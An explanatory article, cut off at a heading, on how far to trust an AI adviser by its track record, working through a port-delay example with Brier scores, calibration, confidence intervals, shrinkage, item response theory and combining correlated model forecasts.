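# How far to trust an AI adviser on its track record when models and conditions change

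## What is a track record, and what does it mean to weight advice by it?

An AI adviser is a computer system, usually a large language model with some software around it, that people consult before making a decision. They might ask it whether a ship will dock late or a borrower will default. Few users can follow how it arrives at an answer, so most judge it as they would a weather service, by how often it has been right. Its track record is the set of its past answers that people can now mark right or wrong, together with the conditions under which it gave them. Weighting advice by a track record means letting those past results decide how far a new answer should move one's own view.

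Weighting advice by the adviser's track record is an old and mostly sensible habit. It is harder to apply to AI systems because developers keep replacing the models, users keep asking new questions, and somebody has to choose which questions go into the record.

The underlying difficulty is how a person without expertise can tell which supposed expert to believe. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Goldman thought track records might be the best of these. Novices can rarely check the premises of a technical argument, so they judge it by its delivery, and a well-coached witness can sound quick and smooth without knowing much. A language model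 writes fluently whether its answer is right or wrong. Agreement among experts means little if they all took their opinion from the same source.

Goldman argued that novices can check some of an expert's past answers even in a field where they cannot judge new ones, because many questions become easy with time. Hardly anyone can work out today whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that date will know. A *resolved question* is one whose true answer has come out in this way. Goldman also conceded that novices only occasionally get hold of a track record; a juror, for example, cannot look up how often an expert witness has been right. An institution with an AI adviser is better placed, since it can keep every answer and wait for the questions to be resolved.

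### Why a percentage correct is not enough

Suppose a port authority's planners have asked an AI adviser 200 yes/no questions of the form "Will this ship berth late?" All 200 outcomes are now known, and the adviser was right on 180 of them, or 90%.

Whether 180 correct answers out of 200 is a good record depends on how many of the ships came late. If only 16 did, a clerk who wrote "no delay" every time, without reading any shipping notices, would have been right 184 times and beaten the adviser. If 100 did, the same clerk would have been right only 100 times, and the adviser's 180 would be impressive. Tossing a coin would have produced about 100 correct answers in either case, so comparing the adviser with a coin shows only that 180 is too many to explain by luck.

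*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts an 1884 dispute among meteorologists about a forecaster's track record. Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had published the results of 2,803 experimental tornado forecasts, 96.6% of which were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct, without any study of the weather. Finley had forecast 100 tornadoes, of which 28 occurred, and had missed another 23.

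Finley's forecasts still had some value. Tornadoes came on fewer than 2% of all occasions but on 28% of those for which Finley forecast one, about fifteen times the overall rate. Replying to Finley the same year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a measure that reflects this. It takes the share of tornadoes correctly forecast and subtracts the share of quiet occasions wrongly forecast as tornadoes. Finley scores 0.523 on it and the rule "never a tornado" scores zero, although the rule had the higher percentage correct.

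### Scoring probabilities

A percentage correct also throws away confidence. An adviser that gives a delay a 55% chance and one that gives it 99% have both answered "yes", and a planner deciding whether to send a crew home would like to know which it was. When the adviser states probabilities, the port can use the *Brier score*: take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), square it, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. For a single forecast of a 90% chance of delay:

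- the ship is late: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- the ship is on time: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Suppose the adviser attached 90% confidence to each of its 200 answers. Its score is (180 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81) / 200 = 0.09. Had it claimed 99% each time, the same 180 right answers would have scored 0.098, because the 20 mistakes cost more. Had it claimed only 60%, the score would have been 0.18. Saying 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Readers who compare published figures should check the scale. The original formula, from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, also adds the squared gap for the event's not happening, so for yes/no questions it gives exactly double these numbers.)

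Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, squared the gap to discourage forecasters from forecasting whatever would score well instead of what they thought would happen. A scoring rule that removes this temptation is called *proper*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by issuing the probabilities they actually hold, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well.

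Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster expects the lowest score by reporting the chance they believe. If they believe the chance is q and report p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. This no longer holds if the score uses the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square. A forecaster who believes 70% then expects 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so exaggerating improves their expected score.

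A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for stating what they believe, whether or not the belief is any good. Calibration and discrimination describe how good it is. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the ships given a 70% chance of delay should come late. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained on only about half of the occasions given a probability of 80% or more, so those forecasters were badly overconfident at the top of the scale. They still showed *discrimination*, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, because it rained more often when they said it would.

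An adviser can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. If 16 ships in 200 come late, an adviser that says "8%" about every ship is perfectly calibrated, and no use to anyone deciding which berth to clear. The Brier score takes in both properties, and Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, reviews the decomposition, long familiar in weather forecasting, that separates them:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

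Uncertainty is the score an adviser would get by stating the overall frequency every time, so it depends only on the events. In a port where half the ships are late, it is 0.25. Suppose an adviser there gives each ship either a 90% or a 10% chance of being late, and ships in the two groups are late 90% and 10% of the time. Its miscalibration is zero and its discrimination is 0.16, so its Brier score is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. In the port with 16 late ships, uncertainty is only 0.074, so an adviser scoring 0.09 there has done worse than the one that said "8%" every time. A Brier score, like a percentage correct, therefore has to be compared with a baseline.

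Buyers who ask only about calibration can choose badly. Resin re-examined a method for adjusting the stated probabilities of image classifiers after training that earlier work had praised for its low calibration error. On average across seven classifiers tested on a standard image set, the method cut miscalibration from 0.063 to 0.009 on the study's scale. But it also raised the Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.78 to 1.83, and the share of misclassified images rose from 4.9% to 11%.

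The split also appears, more faintly, in language models trained to forecast. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained one model on resolved news questions under five different proper scoring rules and tested each version on 965 new questions. The version trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error, while the version trained on the Brier score was best at ranking events that happened above events that did not. Their Brier scores were almost identical (0.1653 and 0.1648), and the main comparison rests on a single training run per rule, so the difference could easily be noise. Of the test events, 28.5% happened, so someone who gave that probability for every question would have scored 0.204. The model scored 0.186 before this training, which is better than that baseline, though perhaps by less than a customer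 would assume from the score alone.

### Weight, trust and reliance

Scores describe the adviser. *Weight* describes how much its answer moves the final judgement, and psychologists measure it with a fraction. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked students for the dates of historical events, showed them another person's estimate, and let them answer again. The weight of advice is then

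(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a berth planner expects a ship to be 10 hours late, the adviser predicts 30, and the planner settles on 15. The weight on the advice is (15 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. The students in Yaniv's study averaged 0.27, so they relied mostly on their own opinions even though accurate answers earned them a bonus.

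The fraction is undefined when the advice matches the initial estimate, and it can miss an effect when the two are close. According to *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, people often keep their estimate after hearing advice near it but become more confident. The formula then gives the advice a weight of zero, despite its effect on their confidence.

A simple model helps show how much weight people should give advice, rather than how much they do. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes a decision maker who averages the available estimates, weighting each in proportion to its perceived precision (one divided by the variance of its errors). With a single adviser, the weight on the advice is r / (1 + r), where r is the variance of one's own errors divided by the variance of the adviser's. If the planner's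 guesses typically miss by 6 hours and the adviser's by 3, r is 36 / 9 = 4 and the weight should be 0.8. The planner who moved a quarter of the way would have been more accurate, on average, by moving further. The figure of 3 hours comes from the adviser's track record. The calculation also assumes that neither party leans consistently early or late and that their errors are unrelated, and the second assumption is doubtful if both read the same shipping notices.

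Perceived precision is a belief about the adviser that can be wrong. *Trust* is a similar attitude, held by the person who takes the advice. *Trustworthiness* is a quality of the adviser, which has it if its answers deserve that trust. Goldman similarly distinguished an objective expert, who has the knowledge, from a reputational expert, whom people widely believe to have it. *Reliance* is the act of following advice. A planner on a night shift may distrust the adviser but follow it because there is no time to check, while a colleague who thinks highly of it may never open the program.

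Liu and Sinchaisri saw something like the colleague's case in an online forecasting game with 69 participants. When getting an AI assistant's advice took an extra step, some people did not bother, and others tried and failed. Measuring how much weight people give to advice already on the screen would miss both groups. The 180 right answers are evidence that the port's adviser is trustworthy, but the port has to find out separately how its planners feel about the adviser and what they do at three in the morning.

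### From "was right" to "will be right"

The port authority mainly wants to know whether the adviser will be right about the next ship, rather than how it did on the 200 that have already docked. Going from "right on 90% of these" to "right about 90% of the time from now on" is ordinary induction, and it needs three assumptions that the authority cannot confirm from the tally of right answers.

One assumption is that the adviser is still the same. If the developer has put a new model behind the old product name, as developers often do, the 180 right answers came from a system the planners are no longer using. The planners can also make this assumption false themselves by rewriting their standard instructions or connecting a different data feed.

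The track record also has to come from the same kind of question as the one about the next ship. An adviser's record on two hundred questions about summer arrivals is weak evidence of how well it will predict arrivals in January, when ice and storms cause delays it may never have had to predict.

Finally, the record must not be a selection of the results, whether deliberate or accidental. Suppose the planners had asked 300 questions and the adviser had declined the hardest 100. "Right on 180 of 200" would still be true, but it would be a poor guide to whether the adviser is right when it does attempt a hard question. A vendor who shows customers only the best 200 results out of a thousand creates a worse version of the same problem.

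Better record-keeping cannot settle which past questions count as the "same kind of question" as a new one, because every question belongs to many kinds at once. Suppose 150 of the port's questions concerned container ships, with 144 right (96%), and 50 concerned bulk carriers, with 36 right (72%). Six of those bulk carriers were due during a storm, and the adviser was right on three. Now a bulk carrier is due and a storm is forecast. The adviser's past accuracy is 90%, 72% or 50%, depending on whether the planner counts all ships, all bulk carriers, or only bulk carriers due during a storm. Choosing among these groups is the *reference-class problem*. Narrowing the group makes its cases more like the new one but leaves fewer of them.

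Weather forecasters face the same choice when they grade their own forecasts. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists, warns in its guide that pooling all results can mask differences in performance and skew the overall result towards the most common conditions. It recommends splitting results into fairly uniform groups, such as by season or region, provided that each group stays large enough to trust. Six ships are too few by that standard, and the planner would still have to decide whether to split the other 194 by cargo type, season or distance travelled. A sensible planner would probably start from the 72% and lower it for the storm, using their judgement about ships and weather to decide how far.

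## How well does past accuracy predict future accuracy when nothing changes?

Even if all three assumptions hold for the port authority (the developer has left the model alone, next month's ships resemble last month's, and the planners recorded every answer), the adviser's 90% could still, by luck, be higher or lower than its accuracy over many thousands of ships. Advisers that are right 87% and 92% of the time in the long run will both sometimes get 180 out of 200 right.

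### The margin of error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that AI developers report a margin of error with every test score. The usual margin is based on the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For the port, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.021. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 86% to 94%.

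This shortcut fails on small records. An adviser that got six ships right out of six has a standard error of zero by this formula, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%, which nobody should believe. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the shortcut when n is large.)

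The Wilson interval behaves better. It contains every long-run accuracy p that would make the observed record unsurprising, with the standard error worked out at p instead of at the observed score. For the port's record the condition is

|0.90 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/200)

and the values of p that satisfy it run from about 85% to 93%. For six right out of six, the same method gives 61% to 100%. Intervals built this way contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

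The interval widens quickly as the reference class narrows. The adviser got 36 of the 50 bulk carriers right, which gives an interval of 58% to 83%. For the six bulk carriers due in a storm, the interval is 19% to 81%.

### Shrinkage and the lucky winner

The Wilson interval uses only the adviser's own answers, but the authority may also know how well comparable advisers do. Suppose they average 84% on such questions, and their long-run accuracies spread around that figure with a standard deviation of 4 points. There are then more advisers at 88% than at 92%, so one that scores 90% is more likely to be a slightly weaker adviser that got lucky than a stronger one that got unlucky. Statisticians correct for this by *shrinkage*, which moves each score part of the way towards the group average. The fraction of the gap that remains is

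V / (V + S)

where V is the variance of true accuracy between advisers and S is the variance that chance adds to one adviser's score. Here V is 0.04² = 0.0016 and S is 0.84 × 0.16 / 200 = 0.00067, so the fraction is 0.70 and the best estimate is 84 + 0.70 × 6, or about 88%. Had the 90% come from only 50 questions, the fraction would be 0.37 and the estimate 86%. (The port would have to estimate the 84% and the 4 points from somewhere, and deciding which advisers are comparable is the reference-class problem again.)

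Shrinkage matters most when a buyer picks the top scorer. Suppose 20 vendors offer advisers that each have an 85% chance of answering any question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. After 200 questions each, the top scorer will on average have about 179 right, almost the same as the port's adviser. On the next 200, it should get about 170 right.

Luck can decide who ranks first even when forecasters are scored on the probabilities they give. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated tournaments in which 300 contestants gave probabilities for 100 events. The contestants' typical errors ranged from almost zero to 30 percentage points. In a contest between two people, the one whose errors were 5 points smaller won about three times in four. But the winner of the whole tournament was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.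 The best contestants gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, while a few of the many weaker ones scored higher because they happened to err in the direction of what occurred.

The effect is weaker when nobody is close to the true probabilities. When every forecaster's typical error was 15 points or more, better forecasters still won more often, but less reliably than one might guess. Aldous also concedes that the simulated errors were independent, whereas real forecasters who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction.

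MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes winning a university department's prediction tournament for the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002 in average score, ahead of a colleague who had been submitting bookmakers' odds. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, a lead over 100 questions starts to look convincing at about 0.02, ten times MacKay's margin. MacKay concluded that the win was probably luck.

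### Rare and costly mistakes

Most of the adviser's 20 errors did the port little harm. But suppose it would do great harm if the adviser predicted that a gas tanker would be late, the port released the tugs and fire crew, and the tanker arrived on time. This has not happened in 200 answers. If each answer has a chance p of containing such an error, the chance of no such errors in 200 answers is (1 − p)^200, which is 5% when p is about 1.5%.

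If an adviser's true rate of serious errors is p, its chance of making none in n cases drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the error rate after n cases without a serious error is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. The port's clean record over 200 ships doesn't rule out an error rate of about 1.5%, or three serious errors in every 200 ships. An adviser that made a serious error in one of every 100 answers would still have a 13% chance of making none in 200.

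Whether this is good enough depends on the costs. If the adviser saves €500 per ship and a serious error costs €500,000, using it saves money overall only if fewer than one in 1,000 ships involves a serious error. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error, fifteen times as many as the port has. A single serious error would raise that number to about 4,700. A port that cannot wait that long needs some protection besides the track record, such as a person who checks every answer about a gas tanker.

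### Easy questions and hard ones

A percentage correct also depends on how hard the questions were. The simplest remedy, which Miller recommends, is to give advisers the same questions and compare their answers one by one. Suppose adviser A gets 180 of 200 ships right and adviser B gets 172 of 200. If they answered about different ships, A's lead is only 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be luck. If they answered about the same ships, disagreed on 12 and A was right on 10 of those, the lead is 2.3 standard errors, because ships that were easy or impossible for both advisers no longer add noise to the comparison.

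Comparing advisers who have answered different but overlapping sets of questions requires adjusting for difficulty. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes several ways to do this. One is to standardise scores within each question by subtracting the average score of everyone who answered it and dividing by the standard deviation. A mediocre score then counts in a forecaster's favour if everyone else did worse on that question.

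*Item response theory* (IRT), which comes from educational and psychological testing, goes further and estimates the ability of the advisers and the properties of the questions together. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that an adviser of ability θ answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. (In the discussion of Brier scores, discrimination was a property of the forecaster. In IRT it belongs to the question.) An adviser whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit above it, the chance is 73% if a is 1 and 95% if a is 3, so a question with high discrimination separates stronger from weaker advisers sharply. Nearly every adviser can tell that a ship already tied up at the quay is not going to berth late, so a right answer there is little evidence of ability.

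Questions for AI models differ widely in discrimination, or how well they separate stronger models from weaker ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) treated safe responses as correct answers on eight benchmarks and found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each. Correcting for such differences can leave the ranking of models largely unchanged. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) ranked 29 models on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic benchmark, by both plain accuracy and ability estimated with item response theory. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.857.

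Item response theory (IRT) needs answers from many advisers. According to *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), estimating difficulty accurately requires models that vary in capability. A port with a single adviser lacks that range, but it could record its planners' own guesses about each ship as a rough substitute.

The two-parameter IRT model also assumes that a more able adviser is more likely to be right on every question, so it can't represent one adviser that is better with container ships and another that is better with bulk carriers. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) tries to remove this limit by adding a term for how well each AI model suits each question.

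### Does skill last?

In the arithmetic so far, we have assumed that advisers have a stable accuracy to estimate. The best evidence on whether they do comes from human forecasters, especially from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 of these forecasters over two years and 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so the researchers standardised scores within each question. Cronbach's alpha, which they used to measure how consistently people did across questions, was 0.88. It would be near 0 if scores were all luck and 1 if they were perfectly consistent.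 The researchers also picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions closed, when people had attempted only 15 on average. On the remaining questions, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart.

*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy in one year and accuracy in the next across all forecasters. About 70% of the "superforecasters", the top 2%, kept that status. The correlation works like the shrinkage fraction above. A forecaster who is one standard deviation better than average this year should, on average, be about 0.65 standard deviations better next year.

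Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, reported that the top 2% of forecasters from the first year did not fall back towards the average at all in the second. But the project had by then put those 60 people into elite teams, and teamwork had improved accuracy even among people assigned to teams at random. The elite teams may therefore have offset a decline that would otherwise have occurred because some first-year success was luck. Many other forecasters also kept the same training and the same team or solo arrangement for both years, so their working conditions may explain some of the persistence in their accuracy.

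Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu studied in 2021 how soon a track record becomes more useful than other information about a forecaster. They used a later IARPA competition, in which 326 volunteers each made at least five forecasts on a pool of 188 geopolitical questions between March and November 2018. The volunteers had first spent about 50 minutes on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. The researchers ordered the questions by when they resolved and measured each person's skill on the first 10, then the first 20, and so on up to 80. At each step they used this skill measure, along with activity level, test results and demographics, to predict the person's accuracy on questions 81 to 188.

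They tried three measures of skill. The simplest averaged each person's accuracy after standardising scores within each question. A hierarchical model also adjusted for how much time remained when each forecast was made, since forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches. The IRT model made both adjustments and also allowed some questions to separate good forecasters from poor ones better than others. They repeated the exercise in a second season in 2019, with 547 paid online workers and 398 questions. The table shows what share of the variation in forecasters' later accuracy each full model explained.

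| Skill measure | 2018, after 80 resolved questions | 2019, after 200 resolved questions |
|---|---|---|
| IRT | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Hierarchical | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Simple | 0.34 | 0.41 |

After only 20 resolved questions, past performance predicted later accuracy better than personal traits did. That figure slightly overstates how quickly past accuracy became the better predictor, because "past performance" included how active people had been. In 2018, until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted later accuracy better than measured skill did, apparently because good forecasters kept returning to update their estimates. Among the paid workers, whose activity varied less, measured skill was the better predictor from the start. A port cannot use activity to judge an AI adviser that answers whenever someone asks.

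IRT's lead in the table is also less secure than it looks. IRT and the much quicker hierarchical model did about equally well on a further set of questions that the researchers had set aside for testing, and both beat the simple average. The choice of measure made little practical difference for combining several people's forecasts.

### How many questions are enough?

Atanasov and Himmelstein advise tournament organisers with the resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions and pick the top 2%. One hundred questions is a common rule of thumb for separating skill from luck, but it is enough only for large differences. MacKay calculates that a forecaster whose probabilities are 10 percentage points off still has a 16% chance of outscoring a perfect one over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* ran simulations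 in which even a fairly large gap in skill was statistically significant less than half the time after 100 questions. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes 1,000 or more hard questions.

For yes/no answers like the port's, a standard formula gives the number of questions needed to compare two advisers, and the software library *evalci* (2026) automates it. If the advisers answer about different ships, the port would need about 200 questions for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 80% accuracy. Detecting the difference between 90% and 85% would take about 680 each.

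### Why thousands of AI answers count for fewer

An AI adviser could supply those answers in an afternoon, whereas the Good Judgment Project's volunteers received 199 questions over two years. Its accuracy may also be steadier than theirs. Kokotajlo suspects that the volunteers' scores understate how predictable accuracy is, because people fall ill or change jobs and stop following the news. But the planners must still wait for the ships to arrive to learn the outcomes, and many of those outcomes share causes. If the adviser fails to foresee fog that closes the harbour for a day, the planners may record a dozen errors that all came from one misjudgement.

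Survey statisticians handle this with the *design effect*, a formula that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes from Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of answers by it gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

Here m is the average number of answers in a group, such as one day's ships, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the port's 200 ships arrived over 40 days, five a day, and ρ is 0.3, the effective number is 200 / 2.2, or about 91. The Wilson interval for 90% correct widens to between 82% and 95%. If serious errors cluster in the same way, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.3% on their rate instead of 1.5%.

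Adding more ships from the same few days helps very little. If a larger port recorded 100 answers a day for 20 days, the effective number of its 2,000 answers would be only 65, fewer than its smaller neighbour got from 200 ships over 40 days.

Miller measured the effect on real tests of Anthropic's models. One reading test, DROP, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. On another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%, so no single correction fits every test. The usual correction also becomes unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the accepted minimum, more than the port's 40 days.

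Asking the same question repeatedly adds even less information. A language model may give different answers each time, and averaging them removes some noise. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller shows that four answers per question halve the variance of the overall score, but that no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from which questions happened to be in the test.

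The port also has to decide how to group the adviser's answers. Ships on the same day share weather, but ships from one company share paperwork. If the adviser misreads that company's date format, it will make the same mistake about every ship the company sends, and the port would miss the connection if it grouped the answers by day.

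## How should weights be set across several advisers, and how fast should old results be forgotten?

Suppose the port authority subscribes to a second adviser and asks both how many hours late each ship will be. The first adviser's forecasts typically miss by 3 hours and the second's by 4. A weighted average of the two forecasts can still be more accurate than either, because the advisers will sometimes err in opposite directions and their errors will partly cancel.

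### The best weights for two forecasts

Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, credit a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger with making this idea popular. Bates and Granger looked for the weights that give the blended forecast the smallest error variance. Assume that neither adviser leans consistently early or late, and let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of their errors and ρ the correlation between those errors. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the blend's error is

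w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the first adviser:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

For the port's two advisers, the answer depends heavily on the correlation.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the first adviser | Typical error, best weights (hours) | Typical error, equal weights (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
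| 0 | 0.64 | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 2.88 | 3.04 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.28 |
| 0.9 | 1.53 | 2.84 | 3.41 |

When the errors are unrelated, the formula weights each adviser by its precision, the same rule that earlier gave the berth planner's adviser a weight of 0.8. As the correlation ρ rises, the second adviser's weight falls, reaching zero when ρ equals σ₁/σ₂ (here 0.75) and turning negative beyond that. If ρ is 0.9 and the advisers forecast delays of 10 and 12 hours, the best blend is about 9 hours, below both forecasts. The second adviser is then making nearly the same errors as the first, only larger, so when its forecast is the higher of the two, both are probably too high.

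With more than two advisers, the port would need the variance of each adviser's errors and the covariance of each pair's errors. To get the weights, it would put these numbers in a matrix, invert it, add up each row of the inverse, and divide each row's sum by the total of all the rows.

A weaker adviser can therefore improve a blend more than a stronger one. A second adviser that also missed by 3 hours, but whose errors had a correlation of 0.9 with the first one's, would reduce the blend's typical error only to 2.9 hours. The adviser that misses by 4 hours reduces it to 2.4 if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about language models, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) gives an example. Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace in that paper's best combination of forecasting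 models. It ranked only third on its own, but its errors had a low correlation with those of the others.

### Combining yes/no answers

If the advisers answer only yes or no, the port can combine them with Bayes' rule. An adviser that is right with probability p, whichever answer is true, multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p/(1 − p). Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying odds, so the weight of each adviser's vote is

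ln(p / (1 − p))

This is 2.20 for an adviser that is right 90% of the time, 1.39 for one that is right 80% of the time, and zero for one that is right 50% of the time.

Suppose a 90% adviser predicts that a ship will be late and two 80% advisers predict that it won't. If the port thought both outcomes equally likely beforehand, and the three advisers make unrelated errors, the odds of a late ship are 9 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 9/16, a probability of 36%. The two weaker advisers together outweigh the stronger one. But if the two 80% advisers are copies of one model sold under two names, the second adds no information. The odds are then 9 × 1/4 = 9/4, or 69%, and the port should side with the 90% adviser.

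(Both figures assume even odds at the start. In the port where only 8% of ships are late, 69% would become 16%.)

Most pairs of advisers are neither copies nor unrelated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the chance that two advisers with error rates q₁ and q₂ are both wrong:

q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁))√(q₂(1 − q₂))

The first term is what unrelated errors would give, and the second is what correlation adds. With ρ at 0.4, two 80% advisers are wrong together 10.4% of the time and right together 70.4% of the time. When both say no, they divide the odds of a late ship by 70.4/10.4, or about 6.8, instead of by 16. The ship then has a 57% chance of being late. In this example, the port should side with the 90% adviser whenever the correlation between the other two is above about 0.22.

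### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time. In a collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

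Models from the same company agreed more than others, but accurate models also tended to share mistakes when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. A buyer could easily have counted them as two independent opinions. Some of the agreement in the study may come from errors in the answer key, since models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question will all appear to make the same mistake. Still, Goel et al. (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

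*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured an even higher correlation in forecasts. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At face value, averaging three such models would reduce error variance by only 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were unrelated. But Spiro defined an error as the stated probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), which raises the correlation. Two perfect forecasters who gave an event a 70% chance would both have an error of −0.3 if it happened and +0.7 if it did not. Their errors would be perfectly correlated even though neither had made a mistake. Part of the 0.77 therefore comes from luck in how events turned out, which no choice of advisers could remove.

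This problem is smaller when models grade or classify something that already has an answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. By the same design effect that reduced the port's 200 ships to about 91, the nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 0.39 × 8), or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the total can never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole test.

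Because of such shared errors, a majority vote can be worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the port in our example could not have known which. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which models ranked business ventures, and the combination of all 20 models also did worse than the best one. These comparisons slightly favor the best model, because researchers identified it after seeing the results, and some of its lead may have been luck.

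Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every adviser fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found that, on open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, they all failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. If all the advisers are wrong on the same share β of the questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. On multiple-choice questions β was close to zero, probably in part because, with so many models and so few options, at least one model picks the right answer.

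Buying advisers from different developers may do little to reduce a port's shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models that judged whether claims were true, using simple classifiers called probes to read the judgements from the models' internal activity. Pairs from different model families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But they accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% of the time against 9.8%), and slightly more often with another kind of probe. This is because, under the formula for joint errors, correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest depended on how accurate the two models were. For the port, a more accurate second adviser may reduce shared mistakes more than one from a different company.

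Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that the port could run before a ship arrives. The port would separately ask each adviser whether the ship will be late and whether it will be on time. If both advisers answer yes to both questions, they must share a mistake, whether or not the ship is late. The check misses every case in which both advisers give consistent but wrong answers, so it gives only a minimum for the rate of shared errors.

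### Cooke's Classical Model

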